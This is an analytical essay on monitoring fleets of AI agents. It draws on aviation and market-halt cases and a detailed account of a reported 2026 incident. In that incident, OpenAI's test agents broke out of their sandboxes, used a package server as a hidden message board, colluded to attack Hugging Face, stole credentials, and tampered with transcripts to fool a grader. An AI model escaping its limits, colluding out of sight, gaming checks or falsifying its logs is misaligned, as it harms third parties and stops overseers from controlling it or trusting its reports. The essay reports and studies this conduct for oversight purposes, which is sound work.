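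Several monitors can together exceed the limit even if each one stays within it. With a one-minute delay, a single monitor with $k = 0.4$ per minute brings the fleet back to its target. Five such monitors correcting the same excess have a combined $k$ of 2 per minute, which produces the growing swings described above.

An intervention can also overload the system that carries it out. Metere's runtime cancels every lease when the fleet's membership or rules change. During an attempt to run the agents with a real security device, about 28 programs tried to renew their leases at once after a cancellation. The device could make only about 20 signatures a second, so some requests timed out and eight programs paused for about a second.

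### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, reconstructs the last two minutes. The aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. Both carried TCAS, a system that warns crews about nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

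| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alarm alerts a controller in Karlsruhe, who cannot reach Zurich by phone |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews about nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:03 | The controller again tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent |
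| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when TCAS told them to climb. The copilot pointed out the new instruction, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU found the international and national rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory.

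The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had issued to either crew, because controllers generally had no automatic link to TCAS and relied on radio reports. The Boeing's captain was briefly flying alone, and then the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency, so the Boeing's crew did not report its TCAS instruction until 23 seconds after receiving it. The controller missed the report because both Boeing pilots spoke at once and another aircraft was calling on a second frequency.

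The alarm in Karlsruhe came 128 seconds before the collision, probably early enough to separate the aircraft, but the warning never reached the Zurich controller. TCAS delivered its instructions to both cockpits, but the Tupolev's crew followed a conflicting instruction from the controller.

BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller says, and that TCAS send its instructions to controllers automatically. Sending them automatically helps only if they arrive in time. Giving TCAS priority works even if the controller knows nothing about its instructions, so a fleet with several monitors should decide in advance which monitor agents obey when instructions conflict.

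### Pauses in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US stock-index futures and a large fund that tracks the same index fell about 5% in five minutes and recovered over the next ten. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes the findings of the joint SEC and CFTC investigation. That morning, traders had orders in place to buy about 100,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. By the time of the plunge, buy orders for only about 1,000 remained. Meanwhile, one firm's software was selling a total of 75,000 contracts, with no limits on price or time.

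At 2:45:28 p.m. in New York, the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange's owner, CME, said the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official report, says that after the pause selling pressure eased, buying increased and prices began to recover. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. This is plausible, but CME has an interest in the explanation, and the order of events does not prove it.

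Trading firms that paused separately did harm in the market for individual shares. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee quotes the official report's finding that trading firms use automatic stops for when their data look questionable. Berman reports that many firms pulled back that afternoon because they could not tell whether the price movements were real. In effect, they halted on an unknown verdict. Halting was prudent for each firm, but it left other traders with fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble's shares fell 36%, and some other shares traded for a penny or less.

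Berman thought a main lesson was that the firms had paused at different times and in different ways. Regulators responded with a common pause for any covered share that moved 10% within five minutes. Later evidence also favours shared pauses. The MWCB Working Group reviewed the 15-minute market-wide halts of March 2020 and concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

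A shared pause gives a fleet's monitor better information only if it lasts long enough for late reports to arrive. Five seconds would be too short for the purchasing agents, because an agent may need 20 seconds to finish its current purchase.

### Acting on an unknown verdict

A monitor that does not know whether the fleet is safe can halt it, slow it down or allow only reversible work.

| Response | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
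|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stopping may itself cause harm | All work stops |
| Slow down | Harm builds up more slowly, and one drastic action is still possible | Work takes longer |
| Allow only reversible work | An action may prove impossible to undo | Someone has to classify the actions |

Halting is the safest response if the agents are safe when they stop. But an agent that stops halfway through a transfer may have taken money from one account without paying it into the other. An agent that stops while holding the lock on a shared file blocks every agent that needs the file. Metere's runtime lets programs request permission before each irreversible step, so they can stop between steps. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests that robots that cannot safely stop at once, such as those in contact with a person, should move to the state that carries the least risk for their task.

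Stopping part of a fleet can also disable the rest. In another of Metere's tests, killing one of 16 linked simulation processes ended the whole job, because the others could not continue without it.

Halting on unknown verdicts interrupts a lot of work if those verdicts are common, and an adversary can trigger a halt deliberately. When two of the four coordinators in one of Metere's tests refused to cooperate, every supervised process paused.

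Slowing agents down is useful when harm builds up gradually. If the 1,000 purchasing agents cut their spending rate to a tenth as soon as they lost contact, they could overspend by at most $3,000 in the next minute instead of $30,000. They would have to do this on their own, because an order to slow down could arrive as late as an order to stop. Halving a vehicle's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter.

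Allowing only reversible work can preserve much of the fleet's output. A coding agent could keep editing its own copy of a program and wait to publish it. But an action may be reversible only for a while. A buyer might be able to cancel an order only until the supplier ships it, so the monitor has to reach a verdict and deliver any cancellation before then. Reversible actions can also cause harm together. A hundred agents that each hold one refundable hotel room could fill a hotel and leave no rooms for real guests.

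An agent can combine these responses. When it loses contact, it could finish any half-completed step, do only reversible work until its lease expires, and then move to a safe resting state. When the fleet restarts, each agent should wait a random time before it resumes. Metere's 16 agents all resumed within about a tenth of a second of each other, and 1,000 agents returning to the same website that quickly could overload it.

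## A test case in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which a model must attack software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to cut it off from the internet and the other agents. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI tested them without some of the safeguards used in its public products.

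The agents could still fetch software from a shared package server, and they used it as a message board. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated with help from the research group Redwood Research. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

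Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to work out the flag for any task without Hugging Face. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated grader, which they believed would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check for this.

### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC.

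| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message on the package server | Only agents |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | One OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool reports network scanning | Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents and their message board, and on-call staff let the run continue |
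| 4–5 July | Agent traffic knocks the server offline, and an alert follows | Responders find that agents have taken control of the server, but the leaders in charge do not know about the board |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume with a rebuilt server | |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board | Only agents |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, though nobody outside the fleet has identified the attacker |
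| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's responders trace it to ExploitGym |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Both know that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

Agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. Counting that as the start of the breach gives these delays:

| From | To | Delay |
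|---|---|---|
| First message | First observation by OpenAI staff | About 14 days |
| First observation by staff | Breach | About 46 days |
| June alert | Breach | About 14 days |
| New message board | Breach | 2 days 13 hours |
| Breach | OpenAI's July 19 alert | 8 days 7 hours |
| July 19 alert | Responders start stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face's disclosure | Link to OpenAI | About 4 days |

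A monitor that took a week to report the May activity would still have left OpenAI more than five weeks to act before the breach. By 19 July, a delay of even a few hours mattered. Two hours and 40 minutes after that day's alert, agents were reading 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

The July 19 alert came from agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes that activity as separate from the attack, and reports no alert from its own monitors about the attack while it was under way.

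Hugging Face did better with less information. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used language models to sort its security alerts, and that the connections between alerts revealed the compromise. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the intruders' last action at 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours after the breach, when the security team had already cut their access. Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it.

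### How the warnings got lost

Some of the evidence never reached a monitor. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about the board and about cheating, and OpenAI recorded it. But OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of written reasoning on models that its staff used for coding, not on research workloads like this one.

Some possible monitor could have told the safe runs from the unsafe ones. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, about 4% used the board, and a reviewer who read 100 complete transcripts chosen at random would have had a 98% chance of seeing at least one from an agent that used it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewer would have had to be another model.

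The agents could also have raised the alarm themselves. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and none did. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. OpenAI could easily have given them a reporting channel, though nothing in the transcripts shows that they would have used it.

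OpenAI collected other signals but did not connect them. Staff saw forbidden messages in May, network scanning in June and a broken server in July, and each could look like a separate problem. The evidence was also split between two companies, since Hugging Face had traces of the intruder and OpenAI had the intruder's transcripts. This is the problem of departments with separate dashboards on a larger scale. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

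Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Searching OpenAI's transcripts for attempts to enter Hugging Face might have connected the agents to the intrusion on 16 July.

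The most serious failure was that some staff understood part of the problem, but the people who could act on it did not know. The May team had seen the board. The June responders had also identified it and worked out that agents were using the server to move through the network. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident.

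Those leaders therefore treated the incident as a compromised server. Their teams rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials and blocked the route that agents had used to gain control. The rebuild also accidentally erased the message board, but nobody set up a check for a new one. Agents had a replacement by 16:01 on 8 July, the day after evaluations resumed.

The delay also affected the agents, because OpenAI trained the research model while the earlier boards were in use. It later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI believes that training reinforced this behaviour and probably made agents more likely to think of using the package server as a board. Acting in May could have prevented some of that training and given responders more time.

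### How well the incident fits

Individual agents committed violations during the attack when they used other people's credentials and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The attack was therefore not a pure case of safe agents forming an unsafe group, and a monitor that watched one agent at a time could have caught many of the violations. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

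The message board itself fits better. OpenAI meant agents on separate tasks to stay isolated. Isolation is a group property because communication takes a sender and a receiver. In May, agents wrote their notes with credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. One agent left a file and another read it, and both used access they were supposed to have. OpenAI could have made isolation a local property by forbidding agents to write to the server at all, just as lower caps turned the purchasing agents' overspending into local violations.

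Working together also let the agents do things that none could have done alone. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not find out how the grader treated that answer. Several agents arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after their runs ended, at some risk to their own tasks. One coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers for such experiments from agents with little computing budget left.

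The board also let work outlast the agent that began it. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then helped direct hundreds of agents. A monitor that treated each run separately would have missed this handover.

The attack on Hugging Face grew in the same way. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them. The next morning, it found a way to extract internal data from a server. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

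METR judges that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones. For the experiments on grading, this follows from the set-up, but for the other milestones it is a judgement because METR did not run the same agents in isolation for comparison. METR also notes that some of the coordination may have distracted agents from their goals. The agents sometimes undid each other's work, and by 13 July they had still found no general way to fool the grader they imagined.

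### Altered transcripts

Agents had tampered with at least 96 of the transcripts that METR examined, about 7%, and parts of these transcripts did not match what the agent had run or what the computer had returned. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the grader, not people. But METR's search missed some tampering, and a more careful forgery would have been harder to find.

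OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR got its transcripts from OpenAI. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI had not observed the cases that METR found. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither report resolves the discrepancy.

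If agents can tamper with their logs, a monitor cannot fully trust any verdict based on them, even one of violation. The risk grows with the number of logs it has to combine. If a verdict depends on four agents' logs and each has an independent 7% chance of containing a false entry, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.93^4 \approx 25\%.$$

This is the chance that the evidence contains a false entry, not the chance that the verdict is wrong, because the false entry might not concern the events that matter.

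A monitor could compare the transcripts with independent records, such as Hugging Face's logs. In the cases METR found, the transcripts also still showed the agents preparing to tamper and reasoning about it. But agents must not be able to reach the independent records either. By 19 July they held credentials for the security tool's sensors and had administrator access to the package server. OpenAI copied the message board for investigators the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had also altered that record, but cannot rule it out.

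### Would other safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the activity. It tested three of them after the incident:

- **Cybersecurity filters.** These would have flagged the agents' output on high-risk ExploitGym tasks. That is weak evidence, because the tasks themselves call for working attacks. A filter that flags permitted attacks along with forbidden ones would have stopped the evaluation from measuring anything.
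- **Codex instructions.** OpenAI gave models the standard instructions and software set-up of Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, their tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its usual level. This is evidence about prevention, not detection. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and a single agent found both the credentials and the first way in.
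- **Auto-review.** A second model checks actions that need special permission before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

The auto-review result is the most relevant because so many steps in the attack were wrong even in isolation, but OpenAI does not report how many runs it tested or how often the reviewer raised false alarms. Auto-review might have missed the May message board, since those agents used their ordinary permissions. METR did not assess the safeguards, though it thinks the cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

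OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions in training and evaluations. It aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, staff left the run going even after confirming that agents were misusing the server.

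If OpenAI had met both targets on 19 July, it would have paused the agents by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before they read the secrets. It would also have needed a quick way to stop them. It is building tools to halt all evaluations of a given type, and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page.

OpenAI is also adding sensors to its computers and setting up decoys that reveal intruders. Its new escalation rules will for the first time cover unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, which was the group-level failure here. The rules will also specify who can pause work, which addresses the June and July failures more directly than another sensor would.

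OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed the board openly and had been using the new one for two and a half days by then. But OpenAI gives no test results to support this. It also used hindsight from the incident to make the monitors in its investigation better at recognising this behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, their ability to catch this incident is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

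False alarms could also be a problem at this scale. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in a thousand, a batch of 10,000 agents would produce ten false alarms, and each could pause an evaluation. Reading every transcript is expensive too. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credit on its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each, although that paid for a dozen searches and a lot of follow-up work.

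### Criticism and later developments

METR's independent investigation covered only part of the incident. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. These limits excluded the message boards in training, the May observation and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot be used to check OpenAI's account of who knew what.

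METR describes other limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says that the report notes every other removal that was important to its conclusions. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis. They made errors that METR took time to notice, and METR cannot rule out that the agents misled it. METR took no payment apart from free computing credit, but it acknowledges that some drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

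Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and criticised its technical report for leaving out the agents' prompt, code and real examples of their messages. METR fills part of this gap by quoting many messages and reporting that agents were instructed to use only the intended weakness. OpenAI's shorter account also quotes some.

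The full story also came out slowly. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July, but it did not reveal that agents had been leaving each other notes since May until the Black Hat security conference in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (2026). The technical report then disclosed the late-May observation and the June alert. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

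Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra. It also reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that European reporting rules may not cover the research model behind most of the attack.
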